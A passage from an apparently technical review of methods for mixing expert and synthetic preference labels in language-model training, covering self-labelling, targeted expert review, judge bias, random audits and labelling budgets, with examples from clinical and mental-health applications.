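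Putting the experts first makes more sense if their labels also determine the later ones. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2024) tried this in *Spread Preference Annotation*, with a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model and the UltraFeedback data. They ran DPO for three epochs on a seed of 2,000 labelled pairs and kept only the prompts, about 58,000, from the rest of the dataset. The model then wrote two responses to each new prompt and labelled them itself, using the reward that DPO implies. The chosen response is the one whose probability has risen more relative to the SFT model, so the method needs no judge prompt or separate reward model. They did this in three rounds, on 8,000, 20,000 and 30,000 prompts, each time running one epoch of DPO on the new pairs with the latest model as both starting point and reference.

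They also softened the least certain labels by treating the 10% of pairs with the lowest confidence as 90% likely to be right in the loss. A model's own confidence is a poor check on labels that its immediate predecessor produced, so they extrapolated from the reference model through the current one to approximate a model with more training, and used that to estimate confidence.

On AlpacaEval 2, the length-controlled win rate rose from 7.6% for the SFT model to 9.0% after the seed stage and 15.4% after the three rounds. Zephyr, which has the same base model and SFT data but used all the UltraFeedback labels, scored 11.8%. Part of that gap could come from training on the model's own responses. With the rest of their procedure unchanged, Kim and colleagues' model scored 11.9% when PairRM labelled the pairs and 9.3% when they prompted the model to act as a judge. Neither run used label softening,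 so both should be compared with self-labelling without softening, which scored 14.4%.

The size of the seed made a large difference. These are length-controlled win rates, with two rounds of self-labelling instead of three:

| Labelled pairs in the seed | DPO on the seed alone | After two rounds of self-labelling |
|---|---|---|
| About 500 | 7.9% | 10.4% |
| About 1,000 | 7.7% | 12.4% |
| 2,000 | 9.0% | 16.2% |
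| About 6,000 | 11.4% | 18.5% |

With 1,000 pairs or fewer, the seed stage alone barely improved on the SFT model. Eeyore's expert set has 250 pairs, fewer than any seed set in the table.

The study describes its labels as human, but GPT-4 produced UltraFeedback's ratings and is also the judge in AlpacaEval 2. The seed data may therefore have taught the model GPT-4's preferences, which would explain part of its lead over PairRM. The experiment does not show how well the method spreads human preferences.

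Self-labelling seems to have spread a preference for length. After the seed stage, the raw win rate was lower than the length-controlled one (7.7% against 9.0%), but after self-labelling it was higher (21.1% against 15.4%). With an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, self-labelling added 9.5 points to the raw rate but only 0.9 to the length-controlled rate. This looks like the double counting that the two-stage formula predicts, since labels that the model computes from its own reward contain no new information about what people want. The rounds instead add coverage, because the model applies the seed's preferences to prompts that the labellers never saw.

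Self-labelling also amplifies chance differences between seed sets. Kim and colleagues drew three random seed sets of 2,000 pairs each. DPO on the seeds alone gave length-controlled rates between 8.7% and 9.5%, but after two rounds of self-labelling the rates ranged from 13.8% to 16.4%. If one expert supplied the seed, that expert's outlook would shape every later label.

### Classifying single responses

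Lee, Lim and colleagues (2025), in *Semi-Supervised Preference Optimization with Limited Feedback*, use the labelled pairs to classify unpaired responses. Their main experiments used 611 or 6,113 labelled pairs from UltraFeedback and 20,786 unlabelled responses from UltraChat, a collection of dialogues that ChatGPT generated.

The model scores each response by its average log-probability per token, the reward used in SimPO. It scores the winners and losers in the labelled pairs, fits a smooth curve to each group, and looks for the threshold δ that would misclassify the fewest:

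$$R(\delta) = P(\mathrm{win})\int_{-\infty}^{\delta} p_{\mathrm{win}}(r)\,dr \;+\; P(\mathrm{lose})\int_{\delta}^{\infty} p_{\mathrm{lose}}(r)\,dr$$

The first term counts winners that score below the threshold δ, and the second counts losers that score above it. An unlabelled response that scores above δ is then treated as the winner against an imaginary response that scores exactly δ, and one that scores below δ is treated as the loser. The threshold moves during training as the scores change.

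The total loss combines the labelled and unlabelled data with a weight that changes over time:

$$\mathcal{L} = \gamma\,\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{labelled}} + (1-\gamma)\,\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{unlabelled}}, \qquad \gamma = \max\big(\gamma_{\min},\, e^{-\lambda t}\big)$$

Here t is the training step, λ sets how fast the weight decays, and γ_min is the labelled pairs' share of the data. With 611 labelled pairs, that share is about 3%, so training shifts from almost entirely the labelled pairs to almost entirely the model's own classifications.

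Lee and colleagues prove that a threshold separating every winner from every loser exists with high probability if the groups' average scores are far enough apart. For 611 pairs and a probability of 95%, their condition requires a gap of about nine standard deviations if both groups have the same spread. The required gap grows with the number of pairs because each pair adds another chance of an outlier. Lee and colleagues treat the theorem as a conceptual foundation, and in their runs the two groups overlapped considerably early in training.

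With a Mistral model and 611 pairs, the method had a length-controlled win rate of 26.7%, against 17.0% for DPO and 18.2% for Spread Preference Annotation. With 6,113 pairs it reached 30.0%, and neither of the others passed 20%. But with a Llama 3 model and 611 pairs, it scored 14.8%, against 14.9% for the best competing method. With 1,093 pairs from a medical preference dataset, plain DPO had the best length-controlled result for a Mistral-based model. The medical models were tested on the same general-purpose tests as the others, so their scores are weak evidence of medical quality.

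Some of the gain may come from imitating ChatGPT. In one example from Lee and colleagues, a guide to sewing on a button, the trained model's answer follows the detailed layout of an UltraChat response on the same subject. The starting models had already trained on UltraChat, which weakens this explanation but doesn't rule it out.

One of their ablations comes close to a test of order. With 6,113 pairs, they compared the decaying weight with a constant one:

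| Model | Labelled pairs first | Constant weight of 0.5 | Constant weight of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-2 | 7.7% | 7.3% | 7.2% |
| Mistral | 30.0% | 29.3% | 27.5% |
| Llama 3 | 20.7% | 19.6% | 18.5% |

Starting with the labelled pairs beat an even mix each time, by 0.4 to 1.1 points. But this schedule also changes the total weight given to the labelled pairs, and Lee and colleagues did not test a schedule that started with the unlabelled data.

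In both seed methods, the model trained on the first labels produces the later ones. Neither study tested training on expert labels and then on labels from an outside judge such as GPT-4, which is riskier because the judge's labels can contradict the experts'.

### Both sources at once

Anthropic's Constitutional AI trained a single preference model on people's comparisons for helpfulness and a language model's comparisons for harmlessness. Each source covered a different quality, so the larger set could not simply override the smaller one. A team building a simulated client could similarly have a judge model check each reply against the client's profile and have counsellors decide which reply sounds like a real person.

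If both sources label the same quality, the case for mixing them depends on how much they differ. Google's 2023 RLAIF study found that reinforcement learning worked about as well with a model's labels as with people's labels for summaries and for helpful and harmless dialogue. When the sources are that close, the order probably matters little, and a team could pool them. Expert labels are worth their price mainly on tasks where the sources differ.

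Mixing can also mean reusing the human pairs in later rounds. He, Fu and colleagues (2026) did this with image-generating models in *SAIL*. They first trained Stable Diffusion 1.5 on 50,000 human comparisons, about 6% of a public dataset. For each new prompt, the model then generated eight images and ranked them by its own implied reward, and the best and worst formed a new pair. In every round, they mixed some of the original human pairs with the new ones.

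When they left the human pairs out of the second round, the results were slightly worse on all three automatic measures:

| Training | PickScore | ImageReward | HPSv2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| After round one | 20.89 | 0.114 | 26.49 |
| Round two with human pairs | 20.95 | 0.173 | 26.65 |
| Round two without human pairs | 20.86 | 0.156 | 26.55 |

He and colleagues call this a significant drop, but only PickScore fell below its round-one level, and only slightly. More worryingly, without the human pairs, images from different random starting points began to look alike while the model's reward scores rose above 90%. A model that grows more confident as its output becomes less varied will probably label worse in the next round, though the ablation stops too early to show this. Keeping some of the expert pairs in every later batch is an easy precaution for any team that trains on expert data first.

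### Cheap comparisons first in reward models

Researchers who train a separate reward model have for years trained it on cheap preference data first. Askell and colleagues at Anthropic introduced this order in 2021 as preference model pretraining, in which the model learns first from comparisons drawn from sites such as Stack Exchange and Reddit, and then from a smaller set of human labels.

*WorldPM* (2025) did this on a much larger scale, with about 15 million comparisons from public forums and models of 1.5 billion to 72 billion parameters. It then fine-tuned the models on human preference datasets of 7,000, 100,000 and 800,000 samples. The forum stage improved results with all three datasets, by more than 5% on many important subtasks. The reward models got better at spotting deceptive features as forum data and model size increased, and the larger models also improved on questions with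 a definite answer. Agreement with the subjective preferences of a small group of people, or of an AI, did not improve with scale. A few clinicians' views on what makes a good reply are subjective in the same way, so forum data is unlikely to replace their labels.

Dou, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-Trained Policy Discriminators are General Reward Models*, use no quality labels in the first stage of their method, POLAR. For each text prefix, one language model wrote two continuations and a different model wrote a third. The reward model learned to give a higher score to two continuations by the same model than to two by different models. These labels are always correct and require only computation. Because they don't indicate which continuation is better, the first stage teaches no preference that the second would have to undo.

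The second stage used 150,000 prompts, each with three responses that company staff with relevant professional expertise had ranked. The best response served as a reference, and the reward model learned to score the second-best as closer to it than the worst. Dou and colleagues also trained reward models without the first stage, and then used each one to train the same 8-billion-parameter chat model. The scores are averages over 20 benchmarks:

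| Training of the reward model | 1.8 billion parameters | 7 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| None (the chat model before training) | 56.5 | 56.5 |
| Human rankings, no reference response | 57.6 | 59.7 |
| Human rankings with a reference response | 59.5 | 60.8 |
| Pretraining, then human rankings with a reference | 62.6 | 63.2 |

Pretraining added 3.2 points with the smaller reward model and 2.4 with the larger. Without it, the reward models still predicted human preferences competitively, and the drop in performance appeared only when they were used to train another model. A team that checks its reward model only against held-out expert labels could miss this difference.

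It is less clear how many labels the first stage saves. Dou and colleagues contrast their 150,000 examples with 15.1 million for *WorldPM* and 40 million for a model called Skywork-Reward. But the same paper also gives Skywork-Reward's training set as 80,000 curated pairs, about half as many as POLAR used, and most of the data behind *WorldPM* came from forums rather than hired annotators. Measuring the saving would require training reward models with and without the first stage on, say, 5,000, 20,000 and 150,000 rankings, and comparing how many labels each needs to reach the same score. The first stage clearly takes far more computation than the second. Pretraining the larger model took 912 GPUs for 175 hours, or about 160,000 GPU-hours, and fine-tuning it on the human rankings took eight.

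It may be better to train the reward model in two stages than the model that generates responses. The synthetic comparisons then can't narrow the range of responses that experts see, and the generating model is trained only once, against a reward model that has learned from both synthetic and expert labels. This requires training and storing another model, which DPO was designed to avoid.

### Schedules that researchers have reversed

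Gou and Nguyen (2024), in *Mixed Preference Optimization*, ordered the training stages by the difficulty of the data. They sampled two responses per prompt from a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model, scored both with a reward model, and treated the pair as easy when the scores differed by more than 2. They first used DPO on the easy pairs, of which there were about 20,000. They then used the resulting model as the reference for PPO on about 60,000 difficult prompts. PPO is a reinforcement learning method in which the model keeps writing new responses and a reward model scores them.

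Tong and colleagues' sequential baseline did very badly on 15 preferences. They also ran it in reverse order, from the hardest preference to the easiest. The table below gives the results of both studies. The first two rows show average reward, and the others show a benchmark average.

| Test | Before | Easy first | Difficult first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gou and Nguyen, PPO or DPO stage-one model as reference | 0.94 | 2.80 | 2.32 |
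| Gou and Nguyen, SFT model as reference | 0.94 | 1.92 | 1.88 |
| Tong and colleagues, small Qwen model | 32.8 | 6.6 | 5.2 |
| Tong and colleagues, 8-billion-parameter Llama model | 52.4 | 23.1 | 14.8 |

Training on the easy data first did better in every row, but neither study isolates the effect of the order. Gou and Nguyen reversed the algorithms along with the data, so their second run ended with DPO instead of PPO. The score came from the reward model that PPO trains against, which may favour a run that ends with PPO. The gap almost disappeared when the SFT model was the reference, so the order mattered mainly because it determined the reference model for the next stage.

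In the runs by Tong and colleagues, both orders left the models far worse than before training. They had split the data by its original source, as a stand-in for the 15 preferences, so "easy" and "difficult" describe the datasets only loosely. Their method goes from hard to easy, and adding that order raised the small model's average from 42.2 to 44.8, but they did not try the opposite order under the same method.

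Synthetic pairs tend to be easier, so these results slightly favour training on synthetic data first. They do not show what happens when the two sources disagree.

### A direct test

None of these studies compares both orders and a mixture using the same starting model and the same synthetic and expert pairs. Such an experiment would be fairly simple, requiring one SFT model, a fixed set of synthetic pairs, and a few hundred expert pairs made from the SFT model's own responses. One run would train on the synthetic pairs first, another on the expert pairs first, and a third on a shuffled mixture, with the same number of updates on each set. Two more runs, one on each source alone, would show what combining them adds.

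This design uses the same expert pairs in every run, so it measures only the effect of training order. Testing the on-policy argument requires one more run, in which experts label fresh responses from the model after its synthetic stage. If that run performs better than the one that reused the old expert pairs after the same synthetic stage, the benefit comes from collecting expert labels after that stage, and a team with old labels can't get it by changing the order of training.

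The choice of reference model would help explain any difference between the two orders. With a moving reference, the two sequential runs should grow more alike as training lengthens. If synthetic-first does better only in short runs, the likely cause is that the later stage overwrites the earlier one, and mixing expert pairs into the later stage might work just as well. With the SFT model as the reference throughout, whichever source comes last should dominate.

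Experts who did not label the training pairs would then compare the models' responses without knowing which model wrote each one. Detecting a true win rate of 60% takes about 200 comparisons, so three pairings of the orders need about 600. For a win rate of 55%, the total is over 2,300. Each order also needs several training runs, since changing the random seed alone moved Kim and colleagues' results by more than two points.

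A team could first simulate all this, using a strong language model in place of the experts and giving a weaker judge a known bias, such as a bonus for bulleted lists. Labels would cost almost nothing, so the team could afford dozens of runs. The simulation would leave out the disagreements among real experts, but it would show whether the order has a large enough effect to justify asking them for 600 comparisons.

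## Sending only the difficult pairs to experts

If a judge model agrees with experts on three out of four pairs, three quarters of the expert labels on a random sample repeat the judge's verdict. A team that could send experts only the other quarter would get four times as many corrections from the same number of labels. Seed-first methods start with expert labels, whereas the methods in this section have a model label the pairs first and then look for its mistakes. Only an expert check can confirm a mistake, so each method relies on an indirect sign of error, such as a label that doesn't fit the others, disagreement between several judges, or a model's own uncertainty.

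### Ranking pairs by reward gap

Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *RLTHF*, look for labels that don't fit the others. They used HH-RLHF, with about 161,000 training pairs of assistant replies, and TL;DR, with about 93,000 pairs of summaries of Reddit posts. GPT-4o labelled the pairs from a short description of the task and the criteria. The team then trained an 8-billion-parameter reward model on those labels and had it score the same pairs again. The reward gap of a pair is

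$$\Delta = \hat r(x,y_w) - \hat r(x,y_l)$$

where y_w is the response GPT-4o preferred and r̂ is the reward model's score. A reward model that sees the data only twice mostly learns the patterns that many labels share. A label that fits these patterns gets a large gap. One that contradicts them gets a small or negative gap, even though the model trained on it.

Sorted from largest to smallest, the gaps form a curve that falls steeply, flattens out and then falls steeply again. RLTHF treats the labels before the first bend as reliable and those after the second as error-prone. It flips the most contradictory labels without human review. The cut-off for flipping is the negative of the gap at the first bend, so if that gap is +3, RLTHF flips every label with a gap below −3. People start labelling at the cut-off, where the remaining labels are most likely to be wrong.

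The next reward model trains on a cleaned set in which each human label appears four times, because a few thousand corrections would otherwise have little effect among so many synthetic labels. The set also includes the trusted labels and some pairs from the middle of the curve, but leaves out a band of doubtful pairs next to the second bend. This band is wide in the first rounds and shrinks as the labels improve. The new reward model then ranks all the pairs again, including those left out, and the cycle repeats.

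To save labels, the team ran the cycle on a random quarter of each dataset, with people labelling 4% of that quarter per round. The final reward model then labelled the whole dataset for DPO. On HH-RLHF, accuracy on held-out pairs rose from 74.7% for GPT-4o to 89.6% after people had labelled 6% of the full dataset. On TL;DR, it rose from 78.8% to 88.0% after they had labelled 7%. These percentages amount to about 9,700 and 6,500 labels, compared with 250 in Eeyore's expert set.

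For the final test, the researchers trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model with DPO on each set of labels. Claude 3.5 Sonnet compared its answers with those of the SFT model on 4,000 test prompts:

| Labels used for DPO | Win rate on HH-RLHF | Win rate on TL;DR |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o only | 49.2% | 59.2% |
| GPT-4o, with random human labels | 52.5% | 59.8% |
| RLTHF | 58.1% | 62.3% |
| All human | 55.7% | 60.2% |

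With 4,000 comparisons, the standard error of each rate is about 0.8 points, so RLTHF's lead over GPT-4o's labels on HH-RLHF is very unlikely to be due to chance. Its lead of about two points over the all-human labels is less certain. Xu and colleagues attribute that lead to the cleaned training set, which leaves out noisy pairs that a fully labelled dataset would include.

### What produced the gain

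The ablation shows that choosing the right pairs did little by itself. It started from labels by GPT-4o mini, a weaker model, and ran for five rounds, by which time people had labelled 5% of the full dataset. The figures are accuracies on held-out pairs:

| Version | HH-RLHF | TL;DR |
|---|---|---|
| Before the first round | 75.0% | 74.7% |
| No human labels | 75.7% | 75.2% |
| Targeted human labels, none repeated and no pairs held back | 75.8% | 76.0% |
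| Full method | 87.7% | 83.7% |

On HH-RLHF, about 8,000 targeted human labels improved accuracy by just 0.1 points over using none. They made a larger difference only when the team also repeated them and held back doubtful synthetic labels. In a separate test that still held back doubtful labels, removing the repetition slowed early gains but helped in later rounds, so holding back doubtful labels is probably more important than repeating the human ones.

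Xu and colleagues calculate that on HH-RLHF, each human label raised accuracy 15.9 times as much under RLTHF as under random selection. This comparison is weakened by the random baseline, which, as they describe it, only replaced some of GPT-4o's labels with human ones, while RLTHF also repeated the human labels and held back doubtful pairs. Targeted labels did hardly any better when they were used only as replacements. A fairer baseline would repeat the random human labels and hold back the same doubtful pairs, but the study does not include one.

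### Who the annotators were

An accuracy near 90% is surprising for this kind of data, because annotators in *TaP* and MultiPref agreed on only about 60% to 80% of pairs. A model usually shouldn't predict one person's choice in an open-ended dialogue much better than another person would.

The appendix to *RLTHF* explains the figure. The study took its "human" labels from the two datasets and collected no new ones. The team trained a reward model on all of the original labels, flipped every label that this model contradicted (25% of those in HH-RLHF and 20% of those in TL;DR), and used the result as the ground truth in every experiment. The labels therefore agree with a single reward model, which makes them much easier for another one to learn. RLTHF showed that it could recover the judgements of such a model from GPT-4o's labels and a small number of corrections, but real experts are less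 consistent than such a model.

The team flipped the labels because human errors fall in the same part of the curve as the pairs that are hard for GPT-4o. RLTHF would have selected exactly those pairs for human labelling, and the errors would have spread to later rounds. Xu and colleagues regard this as an unfair penalty of using public datasets. But a real project would face the same problem, since pairs that are hard for a judge model are often ones people disagree on. The psychiatrists in Jafari and colleagues' study disagreed most about suicide and self-harm, and a method like RLTHF might well send them many such pairs.

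Flipping the labels also changed the all-human baseline. DPO on the original human labels won 51.0% of comparisons on HH-RLHF and 59.4% on TL;DR, only 1.8 and 0.2 points more than DPO on GPT-4o's labels. The original human labels were therefore little better than synthetic ones on these two datasets, at least with Claude as the judge. Expert labels could help considerably more on a specialist task, but RLTHF's results come from general tasks.

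### Human labels as a guide for other models

In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) used human labels mainly to guide and check the models that did most of the labelling. They collected 40 million preference pairs from more than 40 public sources and kept 26 million to train a series of reward models. People took part only in the first stage, which covered about a million pairs in eight rounds.

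In each round, annotators verified a set of "gold" pairs, and language models labelled a larger "silver" set. The team trained a reward model on the silver set and tested it on the gold set. For each gold pair the model got wrong, the team retrieved up to eight similar pairs from the unverified pool. For each pair it got right, they retrieved fewer the more confident it was, such as four at 60% confidence and one at 90%. Several language models then labelled the new pairs, with similar gold pairs in the prompt as examples.

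RLTHF looks for labels that are inconsistent with the others, whereas this method finds errors by comparing the reward model's judgements with people's. When the reward model is wrong about a gold pair, whether narrowly or confidently, the method brings in eight more pairs. It can therefore find confident errors, but only on the kinds of pair that the gold set contains.

The second stage involved no people. If the best reward model from the first stage agreed with a pair's existing label, even with only 51% confidence, the team kept the pair without further checks. Language models relabelled the rest, again with gold examples in the prompt. The team also filtered pairs with a separate reward model trained only on the human-verified pairs. When the team added the 14 million discarded pairs to the training data with their labels reversed, the 8-billion-parameter reward model's average score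 on seven benchmarks rose from 85.8 to 88.6.

The ablations cover only the first round of the first stage. Filtering the new pairs with language models alone raised the reward model's average score by 0.1 points, while human curation raised it by 2.3 points. Including similar gold pairs in the language models' prompts added 0.9 points, which is less than direct human curation but takes almost no extra effort once the gold pairs exist.

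A second set of ablations varied the information and tools the annotators had. From a baseline of 71.0, the score rose by 0.4 points when they saw just the conversation and the two responses. It rose by 1.1 when they also saw a model's description of the task and of what a good answer would need. It rose by 3.2 with the full protocol, which also had them check facts with a search engine and have a language model run any code. Each condition used different pairs, and reward models trained on the three sets beforehand had differed by up to 0.6 points, so the gain of 0.4 could be chance.

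Most of the benefit that Liu, Zeng and colleagues credit to human annotators thus depended on giving them time, guidance and tools. A clinician who quickly picks between two replies may add less than one who checks the guidelines first. The tools included language models, so the judgements were not purely human, although the protocol made annotators responsible for the final decision.

### Clinicians for the cases that split the judges

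A simpler sign of a difficult case is disagreement among several judge models. *MentalHospital*, by Yang, Sun and colleagues (2026), uses this signal to decide which cases clinicians see. It simulates psychiatric consultations to test language models as doctors. Five evaluator models score a doctor from 1 to 5 on empathy, interviewing, clinical notes, diagnostic reasoning and treatment. The preference training applies to these evaluators, each of which started as an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model.

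To produce the training material, 20 language models each played the doctor three times in each of 200 cases. Five language models then scored every stage of the 12,000 consultations and explained their scores. When enough of them gave the same score, the team used their explanations for supervised fine-tuning, which yielded 45,236 examples. When too few agreed, a clinician chose the explanation that best matched the quality of the work. Every explanation with the same score as the clinician's choice became a chosen response, and the others became rejected responses.

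One decision by a clinician therefore produced several preference pairs. If two of the five explanations share the chosen score, the two chosen and three rejected responses make six pairs. If only one has the chosen score, there are four pairs. The project collected 3,823 pairs, so if it used every combination, the clinicians made only about 640 to 960 decisions. The pairs from one decision are far from independent, but this method uses clinicians' time efficiently.

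The team ran DPO for three epochs at β = 0.3, with the fine-tuned evaluator as the reference. They measured their models before and after the expert stage, which Eeyore and LLaMA-Clinic did not do. The figures below measure agreement with experts' scores, averaged over the five evaluators.

| Stage | Weighted kappa | Exact matches with experts |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.759 | 36.0% |
| After supervised fine-tuning | 0.879 | 64.0% |
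| After DPO on clinicians' choices | 0.944 | 79.0% |

The expert stage raised exact agreement by 15 points, or about six more matches out of 40 test samples per evaluator. That is a clear gain, but the test was lenient because Yang and colleagues kept only samples that three experts had scored identically, even though the clinicians' labels came from cases on which the judges disagreed. The study also had no control group in which clinicians reviewed randomly chosen cases, so it shows that the labels helped but not that choosing cases by disagreement did.

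Clinicians didn't review the scores on which the judges agreed, so any bias the judges shared could have passed into the finished evaluators uncorrected. Those evaluators gave human psychiatrists and psychologists an average of 1.22 for empathy, lower than every language model in the comparison, and rated their treatment plans below those of most of the models. Yang and colleagues conclude that models and clinicians have complementary strengths. But the low scores may also reflect a shared bias among the judges towards sympathy that is spelled out at length. The test of agreement with experts can't show whether this happened because it used only text written by models.

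### Does uncertainty find the errors?

*Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain*, by Xu, Lu and colleagues (2025), compares selecting pairs by a small reward model's uncertainty with selecting them at random, using the same number of calls to the LLM judge. DeepSeek-R1, a large reasoning model, judges the selected pairs in place of an expert.

The method separates two reasons a reward model's prediction may be uncertain: the two responses may be about equally good, or the pair may be unlike anything in the model's training data. A better judge has little to add in the first case but can help in the second. Xu, Lu and colleagues therefore measure how far each pair lies from the training data and send the most distant pairs to a better judge. The same distinction matters for experts, since a team that selects pairs only because their rewards are close will pay for many labels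 on ties.

They tested this on RM-Bench, a benchmark of 11,943 comparisons. Its hard subset consists of pairs in which style favours the worse response. The figures are accuracies in per cent:

| Share of pairs sent to DeepSeek-R1 | All pairs, most uncertain sent | All pairs, random | Hard subset, most uncertain sent | Hard subset, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 68.0 | 68.0 | 44.9 | 44.9 |
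| 2.0% | 68.7 | 68.5 | 45.5 | 45.6 |
| 10.7% | 71.6 | 70.0 | 49.2 | 48.0 |
| 26.7% | 76.6 | 73.5 | 56.9 | 54.0 |
| 44.1% | 81.9 | 77.1 | 65.3 | 59.1 |
| All | 88.1 | 88.1 | 78.9 | 78.9 |

Selection by uncertainty did better overall at every budget, and by nearly five points at the largest. On the hard subset, however, it had almost no advantage when the team sent few pairs, and most projects can afford to send only a small share to experts. Even with 44% of all pairs sent, it achieved only 60% of the improvement that DeepSeek-R1 could have made on the hard subset. The rest of the correctable errors were in pairs on which the reward model seemed relatively reliable.

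The selection method made less difference to the models trained with these rewards. When about 18% of comparisons went to DeepSeek-R1, the trained model's length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 was 26.5% with selection by uncertainty and 26.0% with random selection.

The evidence for DPO itself is weaker still. *Random Is Hard to Beat* (2026) compares random selection with active preference learning in online DPO, where the model writes new responses at every step and a judge model labels some of them. With the same number of labels per step, random selection was hard to beat. Active preference learning first chooses the prompts on which the model's own output is most uncertain, according to *CoAct* (2026), which uses a version of the method as a baseline. The method then picks the pairs with the largest difference in implied reward, which are the pairs the model is surest of.

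This seems to be the opposite of RLTHF, but the DPO gradient gives a reason for it. At β = 0.1 and a log-ratio margin of 22, a label has a weight of 0.10 if it confirms the model's ranking and 0.90 if it contradicts it. At a margin of 0, the weight is 0.50 either way. If the model is wrong about a fraction e of its confident pairs, their labels have an average weight of 0.1 + 0.8e, which exceeds 0.5 only if the model is wrong more than half the time. Confident pairs are therefore generally poor choices for labelling, but good ones where the model has learned the wrong rule. In the hard subset of RM-Bench, the small reward model was wrong 55% of the time.

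### Giving doubtful pairs less weight

A team can also reduce the influence of the difficult pairs and pay nobody to label them. Afzali, Jeon and Brbić (2026), in *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger*, trained a very small model, with 125 or 500 million parameters, on a fraction of the human labels. It then labelled the remaining pairs, and they multiplied each pair's DPO loss by a confidence weight

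$$C = 2\big(\sigma(s_w - s_l) - 0.5\big)$$

where s_w and s_l are the small model's scores for the response it prefers and for the other one. If it is 60% sure of its choice, the weight is 0.2, and if it is 90% sure, the weight is 0.8.

On HH-RLHF, a model trained this way with 20% of the human labels scored 70.3, against 69.7 for ordinary DPO with all of them. The score is the percentage of test prompts on which a separate reward model gave the trained model's answer a higher reward than the SFT model's. Each result comes from a single run, so the two are effectively equal. In another comparison on HH-RLHF, the weighted method with 30% of the labels scored lower than full human labelling for a small OPT model (69.9 against 71.9) but higher for a larger Qwen model (75.2 against 72.7).

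The small models agreed with the human labels on only about 64% of HH-RLHF pairs, yet a larger model trained on their labels did about as well as one trained on the human labels. One likely reason is that the weights concentrate training on clear-cut pairs, where labels are more reliable. Using a reward model as the judge may also have helped, since it probably rewards the same broad qualities that a small model can recognise.

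This approach still used about 34,000 human labels at the 20% setting, and it gives less weight to the pairs on which an expert might have knowledge that the small model lacks. It suits general helpfulness better than clinical judgement. Afzali and colleagues also give the most weight to the labels that the small model assigns with the highest confidence, so a confident mistake counts more than it would in ordinary DPO.

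### When the cheap labeller is confidently wrong

Suppose a judge model nearly always prefers the response with a bulleted list, and experts don't. A reward model trained on the judge's labels learns to score lists highly, so it gives these pairs large reward gaps. RLTHF would place them at the trusted end of the curve, where people don't check the labels. The reward gap measures whether a label is consistent with the other labels, so it doesn't detect errors that the judge makes consistently.

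The flipping step can make this worse. The judge will sometimes choose the plain response because it is clearly better. These correct labels contradict the pattern the reward model has learned, so some will end up at the bottom of the curve, where RLTHF flips them automatically. The bias then becomes more consistent than in the judge's own labels.

In LLaMA-Clinic's synthetic stage, the labels always favoured Gemini's note, and the model soon ranked every training pair the same way. A search for pairs with a negative margin to send to the physicians would therefore have found none.

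Using more judges helps only if they make different mistakes, and many judge models share a bias towards length and structure. MentalHospital's panel of five would reveal a mistake that only one model makes, but not a bias that all five share.

Repeated rounds offer some protection. If people correct a few pairs near the boundary where a list tipped the reward model's preference, and training repeats those labels, the next reward model may reward lists less. The gaps for some of the confident errors would then shrink enough for people to review those pairs. This may partly explain why RLTHF did up to 4.2 points better when it spread its human labels over several rounds rather than using them all at once. It works only if the bias also appears in close pairs and the experts' corrections consistently point in the same direction.

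### Random audits

The direct remedy is to have experts label a random sample of the pairs that the method trusts. RLTHF includes a small check of this kind before the first round, in which people review fewer than 0.1% of the pairs, taken from the trusted end of the curve (at most about 160 for HH-RLHF). If they often disagree with GPT-4o, the team rewrites the prompt. This check would reveal a badly misunderstood task, but RLTHF does not repeat it once the reward model has changed.

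A modest audit can find common errors. Suppose a team with 250 expert labels uses 50 to check randomly chosen trusted pairs. If 10% of the existing labels on trusted pairs are wrong, the team can expect to find five errors and is almost certain to find at least one. If 2% are wrong, it has a 64% chance of finding any. Finding none in 50 would still be consistent with an error rate of up to about 6%. The team can't estimate this rate from the targeted labels, because it chose those pairs for being unusual. It would also make sense to audit a few labels that the method flips automatically.

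The rate at which an expert disagrees with the judge is hard to interpret, since experts also disagree with one another. If an expert rejects 25% of the judge's labels, some of those rejections will reflect personal taste. Having a second expert label the same pairs gives a baseline. The direction of the disagreements is more informative, because differences in taste should partly cancel out across several experts, while a bias in the judge shifts its labels the same way each time.

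To audit a suspected bias, the team can sample pairs that test for it. Suppose the judge picks the response with a list in 90% of the pairs where only one response has one. If experts do so in 60% of a random 50 of those pairs, the difference is more than four standard errors. Smaller biases are much harder to confirm. The judge in the earlier example picked the list in only 55% of evenly matched pairs, and distinguishing that from 50% with the usual 80% power takes about 780 expert labels, more than three times Eeyore's expert set. For a bias that small, it is more practical to vary the feature directly, for example by adding a list to a response without changing its content, and count how often the judge's choice changes. Experts then only need to check that the content is the same.

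Random audits can also miss errors because the errors are rare. If one trusted label in a thousand rewards a dangerous reply, an audit of 100 pairs has about a 10% chance of including one. A team building a clinical model would do better to send every pair about suicide or overdose to an expert, however confident the judge is. If experts can only choose between two responses, an audit also can't reveal a fault that both share. LLaMA-Clinic's physicians, by contrast, could correct the note they preferred.

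## What a fixed budget buys

How many pairs a team can send to experts depends on the price of a label and on what else the money could achieve. Studies that compare human and synthetic data usually use the same number of pairs from each source, which hides the difference in price. In *Human or Synthetic?*, Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues (2026) spent the same amount on each source. They trained three open models (Olmo-3-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B) on two tasks, helpfulness and summarising Reddit posts, with budgets of $100, $200, $300, $400 and $1,000. They also tested a $13,000 budget for human data, enough for 10,000 pairs.

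Each run started from an untrained base model, fine-tuned it on the chosen responses, and then trained it with DPO on the pairs for two epochs at β = 0.1. A judge model, gpt-oss-20b, compared the resulting model's answers with reference answers on 2,048 test prompts. The win rates below are averages over two runs.

### Where the two prices come from

The human price of $1.30 a pair comes from a different project. *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022) reports that crowdworkers cost at least $60,000 for 38,961 conversations. That is $1.54 each, or $1.33 if divided by the roughly 45,000 items in the public release. Banerjee and colleagues chose $1.30 as a cautious figure. But each item was a whole conversation in which a worker tried to provoke a model into a harmful answer, which is more work than choosing between two replies. The $60,000 also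 excluded engineering and computing, which raised the total at least tenfold.

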